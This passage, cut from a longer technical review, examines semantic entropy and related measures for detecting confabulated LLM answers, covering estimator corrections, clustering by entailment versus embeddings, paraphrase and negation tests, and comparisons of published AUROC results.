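SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

The printed formula gives every cluster the same weight. If the Paris and London clusters both turn up, the result is 1.20, although the entropy of two outcomes can't exceed 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues describe the estimator as unbiased, which would be true if it averaged over the sampled answers, so that a cluster containing nine of the ten answers counted nine times.

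Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in 2024. They add up the probabilities of the sampled wordings in each cluster, divide by the total so that the clusters' probabilities sum to 1, and put the results into the entropy formula. For the second Paris set, this gives 0.325 once the sample includes all three wordings. Each distinct wording should be counted only once. If a program draws "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, and adds a wording's probability at every draw, the estimate falls to 0.11.

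Dividing by the total also corrects a side effect of length normalization. Long answers have low probabilities because they have many tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues replace an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer with four tokens of probability 0.8 each then counts as 0.8 instead of 0.41. If another answer has a single token of probability 0.5, the two values add up to 1.3, although the probabilities of different answers cannot total more than 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalization has little theoretical justification, though it helped in their early experiments.

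Their third estimator, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. It uses each cluster's share of the sampled answers as its probability, so nine answers naming Paris and one naming London again give 0.325. With only two samples, it is 0 if they share a cluster and ln 2, or 0.69, if they don't, so it only restates whether the two answers were judged to mean the same thing. Ten samples allow 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so the score can take at most 42 values. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version predicted errors about as well as the version that uses the model's probabilities.

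### Comparing two models over shared clusters

Suppose two models each answer the patient's question about the tablet ten times. The first gives eight yes answers and two no answers, and the second gives the reverse. Both have a semantic entropy of 0.500 nats, because entropy depends on the sizes of the clusters and not on which meaning each cluster holds. Yet an answer from the first model contradicts an answer from the second 68% of the time.

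The Jensen–Shannon divergence accounts for this if both models' answers are sorted into the same set of clusters. The researcher pools the 20 answers, clusters them once, and calculates the share of each model's answers in each cluster. An even mixture of the two models is half yes and half no, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Subtracting the models' average entropy, 0.500, gives a divergence of 0.193 nats. The divergence would be 0 if the models had the same shares and 0.693 if no cluster contained answers from both.

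Clustering each model's answers separately would not work, because the program would find a cluster of eight and a cluster of two for each model without detecting that the two larger clusters contradict each other.

As with the meaning part of KL, clustering mistakes can hide a real difference or create a false one. The method also has to group answers by meaning despite differences in style between the two models, which is harder than grouping answers from one model, whose phrasing tends to be more consistent.

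Small samples also produce apparent differences by chance. Two samples of ten answers from the same model have an average divergence of about 0.025 when the model has two common answers, and roughly 0.1 when it has five. A shuffle test shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The researcher repeatedly divides the 20 answers between the models at random and recalculates the divergence. For the tablet example, 2.3% of all possible divisions give 0.193 or more, so the difference is probably real. With hundreds of questions, averaging the divergence over questions before shuffling would make the test much more sensitive.

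### Predicting wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They use the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed may produce a different answer. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

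"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set used 400 test questions. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and semantic entropy measured how much those answers varied in meaning. The model also gave one answer at a low temperature, which was marked right or wrong. The passages containing the answers were withheld, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

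Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted the mistakes with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether its main answer is true, scored 0.698. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller for today's much larger models.

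The gain of 0.10 over ordinary entropy is the part of this result most relevant to meaning, because both measures use the same sampled answers and token probabilities and differ only in the grouping. But the test scores how well a measure predicts wrong answers, so even a perfect measure of meaning would not get a perfect score. Suppose the clusters are exactly right, and the model always gives the same answer to each question it gets right and to 30% of the questions it gets wrong. Semantic entropy is then 0 for all of these questions, and the AUROC is 0.85. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model is right, because a question such as "Name a continent" has many different correct answers.

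Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude consistent errors from their claim. These include misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and false answers that training has rewarded. If a model's answer to every patient is to take the tablet, even for those who should not, its semantic entropy is 0.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A paragraph usually contains several claims, and two paragraphs may agree on only some of them, so clustering by mutual entailment would put nearly every paragraph in its own cluster. Farquhar and colleagues explain that generating each sentence again and comparing the versions doesn't solve the problem, because the new sentence may turn to another subject, such as a person's family instead of their profession. The spread among the versions would then reflect the order in which the model presents its facts.

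They tried a different method on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but not widely covered online:

1. A language model breaks each biography into factual claims, which came to 150 in total.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions to which the claim would be an answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times without seeing the biography.
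4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and calculates the discrete semantic entropy.
5. It averages the results over the questions for that claim. A high average marks the claim as a likely confabulation.

With four answers, the entropy for one question can take only five values, from 0 when all four agree to 1.39 when all four differ. If three agree and one differs, it is 0.56. Averaging over several questions allows the score to take more values.

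Farquhar and colleagues labelled the 150 claims as true or false by hand. Semantic entropy detected the false ones better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But if a user discarded more than a fifth of the claims, choosing them by P(True) left a slightly more accurate set. The test was small, covering one model and about seven claims per person.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, object that splitting a long answer ignores the relations between its sentences. For example, the advice "Take the tablet before surgery. If it is a blood thinner, do not" becomes two claims, and the first is dangerous without the second. Two answers could also agree on every separate claim but attach the conditions to different instructions.

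### Why ten answers give too low a value

Discrete semantic entropy counts only the meanings that appear in the sample, so it tends to be too low. In the Paris example, ten draws miss "London" 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The estimate averages 0.27 over all samples of ten, compared with a true value of 0.325. The shortfall grows with the number of rare meanings and shrinks as the sample gets larger, so a semantic entropy from five answers is not comparable with one from fifty, even for the same model.

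McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n

where n is the number of answers and f₁ the number of meanings that appear exactly once. Many one-off meanings suggest that further sampling would find more. If ten answers form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, then f₁ is 2 and C is 0.8. This assigns a fifth of the probability to meanings that have not yet appeared.

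The Chao–Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy. With pᵢ for a cluster's share of the sample,

H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

Multiplying by C lowers the shares of the observed meanings to leave some probability for the missing ones. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in n draws. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings, because each one that appears represents others that did not. For clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the plain estimate is 1.09 and the corrected one is 1.42.

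If no meaning appears exactly once, C equals 1 and the correction treats the sample as complete. If every answer has its own meaning, C equals 0 and the correction gives no usable estimate. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings from the similarities between answers, using the spectral count described below. Their hybrid method takes the larger of the two estimates, or the spectral count alone when every answer has a different meaning. They define coverage as the share of possible meanings that appear in the sample, whereas Good–Turing estimates the total probability of those meanings. The two definitions agree when all meanings are equally likely but can differ otherwise, so the hybrid is best understood as a practical approximation.

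McCabe and colleagues tested the correction by comparing estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy computed from 100 answers and their token probabilities. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across five models with up to 12 billion parameters.

| Question set | Plain estimate | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reasoning over several documents) | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 |
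| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 |
| Questions with many right answers | 0.35–1.91 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 comparisons. But with an error of 0.69 to 0.83 on BioASQ, a typical estimate is off by 0.8 to 0.9 nats, which is more than the difference in entropy between a model that always gives one answer and a model evenly split between two. The reference values are also estimates, since 100 answers can miss rare meanings.

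A wrong value does less harm when a researcher only wants to rank questions by risk. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested their own measure of spread with different numbers of answers. Its average AUROC was 0.729 with three answers, 0.809 with ten, and still 0.809 with fifty. Ten answers may therefore be enough to identify the questions a model is guessing on, but too few to measure how widely its answers vary.

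The bias can also offset the increase in entropy from wrongly splitting paraphrases into separate clusters, so an estimate can be close to the true value even though both steps introduce errors.

### Graded versions

Clustering treats every pair of answers as either the same or different in meaning, even when one gives a full date and the other only the year. Several newer measures use degrees of similarity instead, but lose some information.

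The spectral count estimates how many meanings a sample contains. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, an NLI model gives the probability that one answer entails the other, in each direction, and the method averages the two. It treats these averages as the strengths of links in a network of answers. It then calculates the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix whose small eigenvalues show how nearly the network falls into separate parts. The count is

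U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

If all links are 1 within a meaning class and 0 between classes, U is the number of classes. For two answers with a link of strength w, U is 2/(1 + w). "1 October 1998" entails "in 1998" but not the reverse, so an NLI model that gave entailment probabilities of 1 and 0 for the two directions would produce a link of 0.5 and a U of 1.33 meanings.

The number of distinct meanings does not reflect how often each one occurs. Nine answers naming Paris and one naming London give a count of 2, as do five of each, but the semantic entropy is 0.325 in the first case and 0.693 in the second.

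Kernel language entropy does use the frequencies. According to Xia and colleagues, it represents the similarities between answers as a matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues. In the simplest case, two answers with similarity s give the eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 when s is 1, 0.20 when s is 0.9, 0.56 when s is 0.5 and 0.69 when s is 0. If answers in the same class have a similarity of 1 and answers in different classes have a similarity of 0, the result equals discrete semantic entropy. Published versions are more complicated because they derive the matrix from a network of answers.

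The user loses the list of meanings. A high score shows that the answers differ, but not which groups they form, so the user can't compare cluster shares between two models. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy, which also uses similarities between pairs, has the same drawback. McCabe and colleagues add that the user has to choose its similarity function and a scale setting, which makes the score harder to interpret.

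*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clusters but forms them from embeddings. The method joins each answer to the question, embeds the result, and clusters the vectors around medoids, which are real answers at the centres of their clusters. It tries between two and ten clusters, rejects any arrangement in which a cluster's members are, on average, too far from their medoid, and chooses among the rest by how compact and well separated the clusters are. A user can read the medoids to see what kind of answer each cluster contains.

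This method had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 combinations of four models and five question sets. The improvements were small. With Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B, its largest gain over semantic entropy was 0.017, less than the stated margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues chose the method's two cutoffs separately for each combination, using answers already marked right or wrong. The original semantic entropy doesn't need marked answers. All four models are several years old.

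The procedure considers a single cluster only when all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten answers that give the same advice in different words would therefore normally be split into at least two clusters, giving an entropy above 0. Error-prediction tests on short factual questions rarely expose this mistake, because the wrong answers usually differ in both wording and meaning.

The cutoffs may also be too strict for free paraphrases. If the encoder gave the same cosines as the encoder in Cao's polar bear example, the average cutoff for one of the four models would allow the example sentence to be grouped with its negation but not with its paraphrase.

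### Recent error-detection scores

Li and Du tested ten measures on four Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using trivia, biomedical questions, Google searches and questions about a passage. For each measure, the table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC among the four models.

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.793–0.807 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.793–0.803 |
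| Kernel language entropy | 0.793–0.816 |
| Number of clusters | 0.790–0.796 |
| Spectral count | 0.778–0.786 |
| Mean distance between embeddings | 0.732–0.751 |
| Li and Du's measure | 0.809–0.828 |

Semantic entropy thus does about as well on these models as it did in 2024. Mean embedding distance, which Grewal and colleagues found better than semantic entropy, is 0.06 to 0.07 worse here. The difference between the two studies shows how much such rankings depend on the questions, the models and how researchers mark the answers.

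The spectral count's rank varies just as much between studies. It scored below semantic entropy in 14 of Li and Du's 16 combinations of model and question set, but McCabe and colleagues had ranked it among their top three methods, ahead of semantic entropy. One possible reason is that Li and Du used the same similarity scores for all the measures, combining entailment with embeddings, whereas McCabe and colleagues used entailment alone. McCabe and colleagues also ranked methods by how often each one beat the others, so a method could rank high by winning many comparisons narrowly.

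Li and Du's own measure lets an answer belong partly to several clusters and uses a version of entropy that gives more weight to common meanings. Its lead over semantic entropy on the smallest model was 0.008. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because they chose the strength of the weighting after comparing settings on the same model and question sets, where the average AUROC ranged from 0.781 to 0.809. Their tests also suggest that entailment works slightly better than embeddings as a measure of similarity. Relying almost entirely on entailment gave 0.804, compared with 0.794 for embeddings.

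Xia and colleagues found that performance depends heavily on the questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy was among the best methods on trivia and school mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, it did poorly, and methods that asked the model to assess its own answer did best. When a model is guessing at almost everything, nearly every question gets a high score, so a measure of spread does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

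In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the weakest result for semantic entropy. They used Mistral-7B to answer questions from seven combined question sets. Semantic entropy with NLI clusters had an AUROC of 0.595, while BEACON, their classifier trained on 31 features including semantic entropy, reached 0.812. They conclude that no single signal is enough to detect false answers.

Several choices in the study probably lowered the score for semantic entropy. Bera and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes unlikely answers rarer. If "London" is a single token with probability 0.1 at a temperature of 1, its probability drops to about 0.04 at 0.7. One version of the measure uses only five draws, which would miss "London" 81% of the time, compared with 35% for ten draws at a temperature of 1.

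They also marked an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with that of a reference answer, so their labels share the weaknesses of any cosine cutoff. Random mislabelling pulls an AUROC towards 0.5. If a random 15% of the answers under each label were mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.79 would appear as 0.70. Label errors could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

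Some of the trained classifier BEACON's apparent advantage over semantic entropy may come from telling question sets apart. The share of wrong answers ranges from 27% in one set to 85% in another. Given the set sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list, a classifier could reach an AUROC of about 0.78 just by recognizing which set a question came from. Within single sets, BEACON scored between 0.54 and 0.75, always below its score on the combined sets.

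Bera and colleagues list sizes that add up to 6,017 questions, but they state a total of 7,617. They also treat another entropy feature's AUROC of 0.281 on its own as a weak result. A score that far below 0.5 is informative, because reversing the feature would raise its AUROC to 0.719, the highest of any single feature in their comparison.

Part of the low score probably still reflects a real limit of the method. One of the seven question sets includes unanswerable questions, and Bera and colleagues observe that Mistral-7B consistently makes up answers to these instead of declining. Another set contains only yes-or-no questions, where a model can easily repeat the same wrong answer. In both cases the sampled answers may agree but be wrong, and better clustering would not help.

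## Tests with paraphrase, formatting and small changes of meaning

Error-detection scores show only indirectly whether a measure responds to meaning. A more direct test is to alter either the wording or the meaning of an answer and see whether the measure's score changes.

### The two requirements

A measure d of difference in meaning should be close to 0 when an edit changes only an answer's surface form, as in d(a, p), where p is a paraphrase of answer a. It should be clearly larger when an edit changes the meaning, as in d(a, m), where m is an answer with a different meaning from a.

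A study that reports only stability under paraphrase, or only sensitivity to changes of meaning, can make a bad measure look good. A measure that gives every pair of answers a score of 0 is perfectly stable under paraphrase but detects no changes of meaning. A measure that gives 0 to identical texts and 1 to all others detects every change of meaning, but it gives the same score to an added comma. Both measures have an AUROC of 0.5 on a test set that mixes paraphrases with changes of meaning.

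### Two early tests

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) collected 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Their program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as likely. They also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with similar words in a new order.

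After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERT, an early transformer model, classified over 90% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly but only 33% of PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so labelling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85%. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but the Quora pairs had done little to teach it this, since 80% of those with identical words were paraphrases. *ParaFusion* (2024) describes a considerable portion of PAWS as noisy but rates the human-labelled portion as high quality.

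PAWS tests sentence pairs with similar wording, while *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) seeks paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested measures of spread. They had crowd workers write five replies to a prompt, with content as varied as possible. The workers then picked one reply and rephrased it five times. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a set of rephrasings includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A measure of spread in meaning should score the first set higher.

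For comparison, Tevet and Berant had language models write sets of replies at different sampling temperatures. The table gives the range of rank correlations across three writing tasks. Distinct-n is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique. The human score comes from other workers who rated the diversity of each set.

| Score | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with varied content |
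|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76–0.91 | 0.33–0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.69–0.88 | 0.40–0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.65–0.80 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Human rating | 0.69–0.81 | 0.63–0.85 |

With equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets, a score without ties can't correlate with content above 0.87, so the human scores' correlation of 0.85 is close to that limit. Converted to AUROCs, the content results are about 0.69–0.83 for distinct-n, 0.84–0.94 for embeddings and 0.86–0.99 for human scores.

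Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of the replies, because word-based scores tracked temperature most closely. The high-temperature sets also contained nonsense such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", which adds new word sequences but no clear content. Current models write far more coherently than the ones used in the study, such as GPT-2, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

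Even the rephrased sets differed slightly in wording from the varied ones. Tevet and Berant therefore selected 3,000 sets in which distinct-n did not correlate with content. All the automatic scores based on neural networks did substantially worse on these sets. For replies in a dialogue, the best of them had a correlation of 0.6 with content, compared with 0.7 for people.

### Controlled edits to sentences

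More recent work applies one kind of edit at a time. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used a parser to turn each sentence into a graph showing who does what to whom. They then used a rule to change one part of the graph and another program to turn the result back into a sentence. For example, swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake".

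An altered sentence was kept only if an NLI model labelled it a contradiction of the original with over 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and judged that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them.

Li, Michail and colleagues then gave 29 encoders the original sentence, a paraphrase and the altered version. An encoder failed if it placed the altered version as close to the original as the paraphrase, or closer.

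| Edit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Add a negation | 29.2% |
| Swap two roles | 20.8% |
| Remove a detail | 10.3% |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 8.7% |

The failure rate depends on the paraphrases as well as the edits. Li, Michail and colleagues used paraphrases from PAWS, which keep most of the original words, and paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which keep far fewer. The best encoder scored 0.95 with the PAWS paraphrases and 0.80 with the ChatGPT ones, on a measure that combines accuracy on these comparisons with AUROC. A bge-base encoder's score fell from 0.95 to 0.69. These results are consistent with the Frias audit and Cao's results.

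Encoders' ranks on MTEB, a widely used general benchmark, correlated only moderately (0.54) with their ranks in this test. Of the 29 encoders, the one ranked highest on MTEB came 19th in this test.

The failure rates may be too low. The annotators rated 34–45% of the altered sentences as less fluent than the originals, and an encoder might place a sentence further away just because it is awkward. The test also can't show whether NLI models do better than embeddings, since it includes only changes of meaning that an NLI model had already recognised.

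### NLI verdicts that change under paraphrase

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested whether NLI models meet the first requirement. "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face". Their procedure had three steps:

1. They ran six NLI models, all trained on the MNLI sentence pairs, and kept the pairs that each model labelled correctly.
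2. A language model wrote five paraphrases of the second sentence in each pair. They kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model being tested labelled it and the original sentence as entailing each other.
3. They replaced the second sentence with each paraphrase and checked whether the NLI model's label changed.

Two annotators examined 100 of the paraphrases and judged 99% to be equivalent to the originals.

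For 12.9% of MNLI pairs, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the label. On two other collections, SNLI and ANLI, the average was 23.7%. Any single paraphrase is less likely to change the label. On MNLI, the chance is between 2.6%, if only one of the five changes the label of each affected pair, and 12.9%, if all five do. The worst results came from ANLI, where the models had labelled only 27–53% of the original pairs correctly. With three possible labels, many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a paraphrase can easily change. For DeBERTa-large, the type of model that Kuhn and colleagues used for clustering, at least one paraphrase changed the label of 11.5% of MNLI pairs and 13.4% of SNLI pairs.

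Arakelyan and colleagues report that more than half of the label changes were to the opposite label, but they include every change from neutral, which has no opposite. When the original prediction for an MNLI pair was entailment, at least one paraphrase changed the label in 13.4% of cases, but changed it to contradiction in only 2.8%. A change from entailment to neutral is still enough to split a cluster.

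These changes are also direct evidence that the classifiers' labels are not transitive. The model labelled the first sentence as entailing the second, and the second as entailing its paraphrase, but did not label the first as entailing the paraphrase. When labels are not transitive, clusters depend on the order of the answers. Embeddings would not have helped find the unstable cases, because paraphrases that changed the label were about as close to the original as those that didn't.

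The study covers only the first requirement, and a classifier that labelled everything as entailment would have met it perfectly. The study also can't show how often clustering separates paraphrases, because its second step removed every paraphrase that the NLI model failed to recognise, and those are the ones a clustering program would put in the wrong group.

### The edits one by one

Suppose a patient asks, "What should I do about my medicine before surgery?" and the reference answer is "You must take the 5 mg tablet before surgery."

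The prediction for token-likelihood divergences is the same for every edit. If one model gives the reference probability 0.9 and an edited version probability 0.1, and a second model does the reverse, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 9, or 1.76 nats, whether the edit adds a comma or the word "not". Embedding and entailment measures need a separate prediction for each edit.

An answer reworded with synonyms, such as "You must swallow the 5 mg pill ahead of the operation", should fall in the same cluster as the reference. Embedding distance will probably grow with the number of replaced words, as it did in the Frias audit. NLI verdicts mostly stay the same, except in the cases that Arakelyan and colleagues found.

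Reordering the sentence to "Before surgery, you must take the 5 mg tablet" should make little difference to either measure. The encoders' high scores with PAWS paraphrases support this for embeddings. But reordering can also change the meaning by swapping who does what to whom, and such swaps misled the encoders in about a fifth of cases.

**Bullet points and Markdown.** Markdown uses symbols to mark headings, bold text and lists. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes edits intended to preserve meaning, can remove these symbols, double some of the spaces or replace the numbers in a list with dashes. These edits change the tokens but usually not what the text entails. Replacing numbers with dashes can cause confusion, though, if the patient later has to "repeat step 2", because the steps are no longer numbered.

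*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of search systems that supply documents to language models, measured how much an author's name contributes to the similarity encoders find between texts. Changes to capital letters, punctuation and accents typically altered that contribution by less than 12%, while changes to the layout altered it by up to 21.8%. These figures suggest that encoders are less sensitive to small typographical changes than to layout changes, but the evidence is indirect because the figures don't give the distance between an answer and its reformatted version.

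A measure that is sensitive to formatting can report a false difference between two models that give the same advice, because models can differ consistently in layout. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced everything in models' answers except the Markdown with "xxx" and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. The classifier was right 73.1% of the time for commercial chat models and 77.7% for open models tuned to follow instructions.

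Adding "Good question!" to an answer should not affect entailment, because it makes no claim about the medicine, but it can change the answer's embedding. In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, conversational filler in search queries lowered cosine similarity by 20–40%, and larger encoders were about 20–25% more stable. A 20% drop would take a similarity of 0.90 to 0.72, below the 0.85 that Bera and colleagues required for a correct answer.

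A hedge such as "probably" changes the claim, so a strict entailment test classifies the hedged answer and the reference as different in meaning, but an encoder gives them similar embeddings because the wording differs only slightly.

**Translation.** "Vous devez prendre le comprimé de 5 mg avant l'opération" means the same as the reference but shares almost no words with it. Entailment can hold between sentences in different languages, but a classifier trained only on English may not reliably recognise it. An encoder trained on translated pairs should place the two sentences close together, but an English-only encoder probably would not.

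**Negation.** "You must not take the 5 mg tablet before surgery" contradicts the reference, so an accurate entailment test tells the two apart. Sentence Smith, Cao and the Frias audit all found that embeddings often change too little when a sentence is negated.

**A changed number.** An answer of "50 mg" also contradicts an answer of "5 mg". In the Frias audit, embeddings did even worse on changed quantities than on negation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give indirect evidence that NLI models are more sensitive than embeddings to wrong results. They stopped a model from writing out its reasoning before answering school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell. An NLI-based diversity score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while the embedding-based score stayed the same. They attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers.

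Changing "must" to "should" weakens an obligation. "You must take the tablet" arguably entails "You should take the tablet", but not the reverse. A strict test therefore treats the two sentences as different in meaning, while the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies treats them as the same. In the Frias audit, embeddings performed worst on edits of this kind.

In the table, E marks a result from a direct test of that kind of edit, and R marks a prediction based on the definition or on indirect evidence.

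| Edit | Should the score move? | Token-likelihood divergence | Embedding distance | Mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | no | moves (R) | moves (E) | mostly still (E) |
| Reordering, same meaning | no | moves (R) | moves little (E) | still (R) |
| Swapped roles | yes | moves (R) | often too little (E) | moves (R) |
| Bullet points, Markdown | usually no | moves (R) | moves somewhat (R) | still (R) |
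| Filler | no | moves (R) | moves (E) | still (R) |
| Hedge | depends on the question | moves (R) | moves little (R) | moves (R) |
| Translation | no | moves (R) | depends on the encoder (R) | depends on the classifier (R) |
| Negation | yes | moves (R) | often too little (E) | moves (R) |
| Changed number | yes | moves (R) | too little (E) | moves (R) |
| "Must" to "should" | depends on the question | moves (R) | too little (E) | moves (R) |

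The predictions are best for mutual entailment, but most of them assume an accurate classifier. The NLI model in the Frias audit performed close to chance on the separately written edits, so a developer should test the chosen classifier on each kind of edit before relying on these predictions.

### How far the measures agree with one another

If semantic entropy measured the same thing as word-based scores, researchers could use the word-based scores, which take less computation. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of measure on three tasks: solving practical problems with everyday objects, proposing research ideas and writing stories. At each step of a solution, a model wrote ten possible next steps. Tan and colleagues clustered these by mutual entailment and calculated their semantic entropy.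 The table shows its rank correlation with distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

| Model | Practical problems | Research ideas | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

The correlations are moderate at best, and two are negative. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the ten samples share, so it should fall as entropy rises. Its correlation with entropy ranged from −0.48 to 0.12. The correlation with average cosine similarity was negative in all 12 cases, as expected, but ranged from −0.56 to −0.02.

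Tan and colleagues argue that weak correlations are a good sign, because semantic entropy is supposed to measure something other than wording. But clustering mistakes would also weaken the correlations, and there is some reason to suspect such mistakes. The NLI model used for clustering agreed with human labels on 78% of 55 test pairs, and Tan and colleagues chose it because it scored best on those same pairs. The other five models they tried scored 47–73%, and labeling every pair as different would have scored 53%.

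The entropies are also close to their maximum, so the measure had little room to vary. Ten samples can have an entropy of at most ln 10, or 2.30. The models' averages on the practical problems ranged from 1.96 to 2.19, which is what seven to nine equally common meanings would give. The models may have proposed that many different ideas, or the strict test may have separated steps that differed only in a detail.

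Human judgements give better support for semantic entropy. Three annotators compared the range of ideas from three models on 50 practical problems. Tan and colleagues measured each score's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Semantic entropy scored 0.56, cosine similarity between embeddings 0.49 and the word-based scores 0.34–0.37. When they averaged semantic entropy over five solution paths instead of one, its kappa fell to 0.48. Its advantage over the word-based scores is therefore more convincing than its advantage over cosine similarity.

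Measures can also move in opposite directions on the same answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, with a version trained to reason. On story prompts, a word-based diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model expresses much the same content in more varied words. But embedding distance also falls when texts share a topic, tone or layout. Their NLI-based score shows that the trained model's stories still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, so the drop in embedding distance alone can't show that the stories had become the same.

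### Stripping formatting and extracting the answer

Researchers can remove some surface differences before comparing answers, a step called normalisation. In the capital-city example, models P and Q differ only in how often they write "It's Paris" instead of "Paris". A program that extracts the city name reduces both to 90% Paris and 10% London, so the KL divergence between them falls from 0.527 to 0. The divergence between P and R falls from 0.416 to 0.226, which is the part due to differences in meaning. For answers this short, extraction gives the same result as correct clustering and needs no entailment model.

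Formatting is harder to remove safely. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for programs that convert documents into text, revises an older score that accepted only one way of marking bold text. Writing two underscores instead of two asterisks, which has the same effect, could lower the score by up to 67 points. The new version treats the two as equal but heavily penalizes lost strikethrough, because a reader would think a crossed-out fee still applied. A missing bold label lowers the score by 1.7 points, while a crossed-out fee that comes out as plain text limits the score to 90. Similarly, if a model's answer crosses out "5 mg" and writes "10 mg" after it, removing the formatting makes both doses look current.

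*What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) measured the loss from removing formatting in a task that depends on it. A model had to find the requirements that a document's author had marked. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked requirements it found with the share of its choices that were right, was 0.690 when the text kept the author's marks and 0.075 when the text was plain. Most answers to patients lose far less than this, but those that contain corrections, warnings or ranked options may lose something important.

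Extracting only the answer discards more. "Take the tablet, unless it is a blood thinner" may become "Take the tablet", so two models would appear to agree even if only one of them gave the warning. It also removes hedges and reasons. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their reasoning models' output before calculating any score, and they note that their results therefore describe the diversity of final answers, not of the reasoning behind them. Removing the reasoning suits a study of whether a model's advice has changed, but not one of whether it can solve a problem in several ways.

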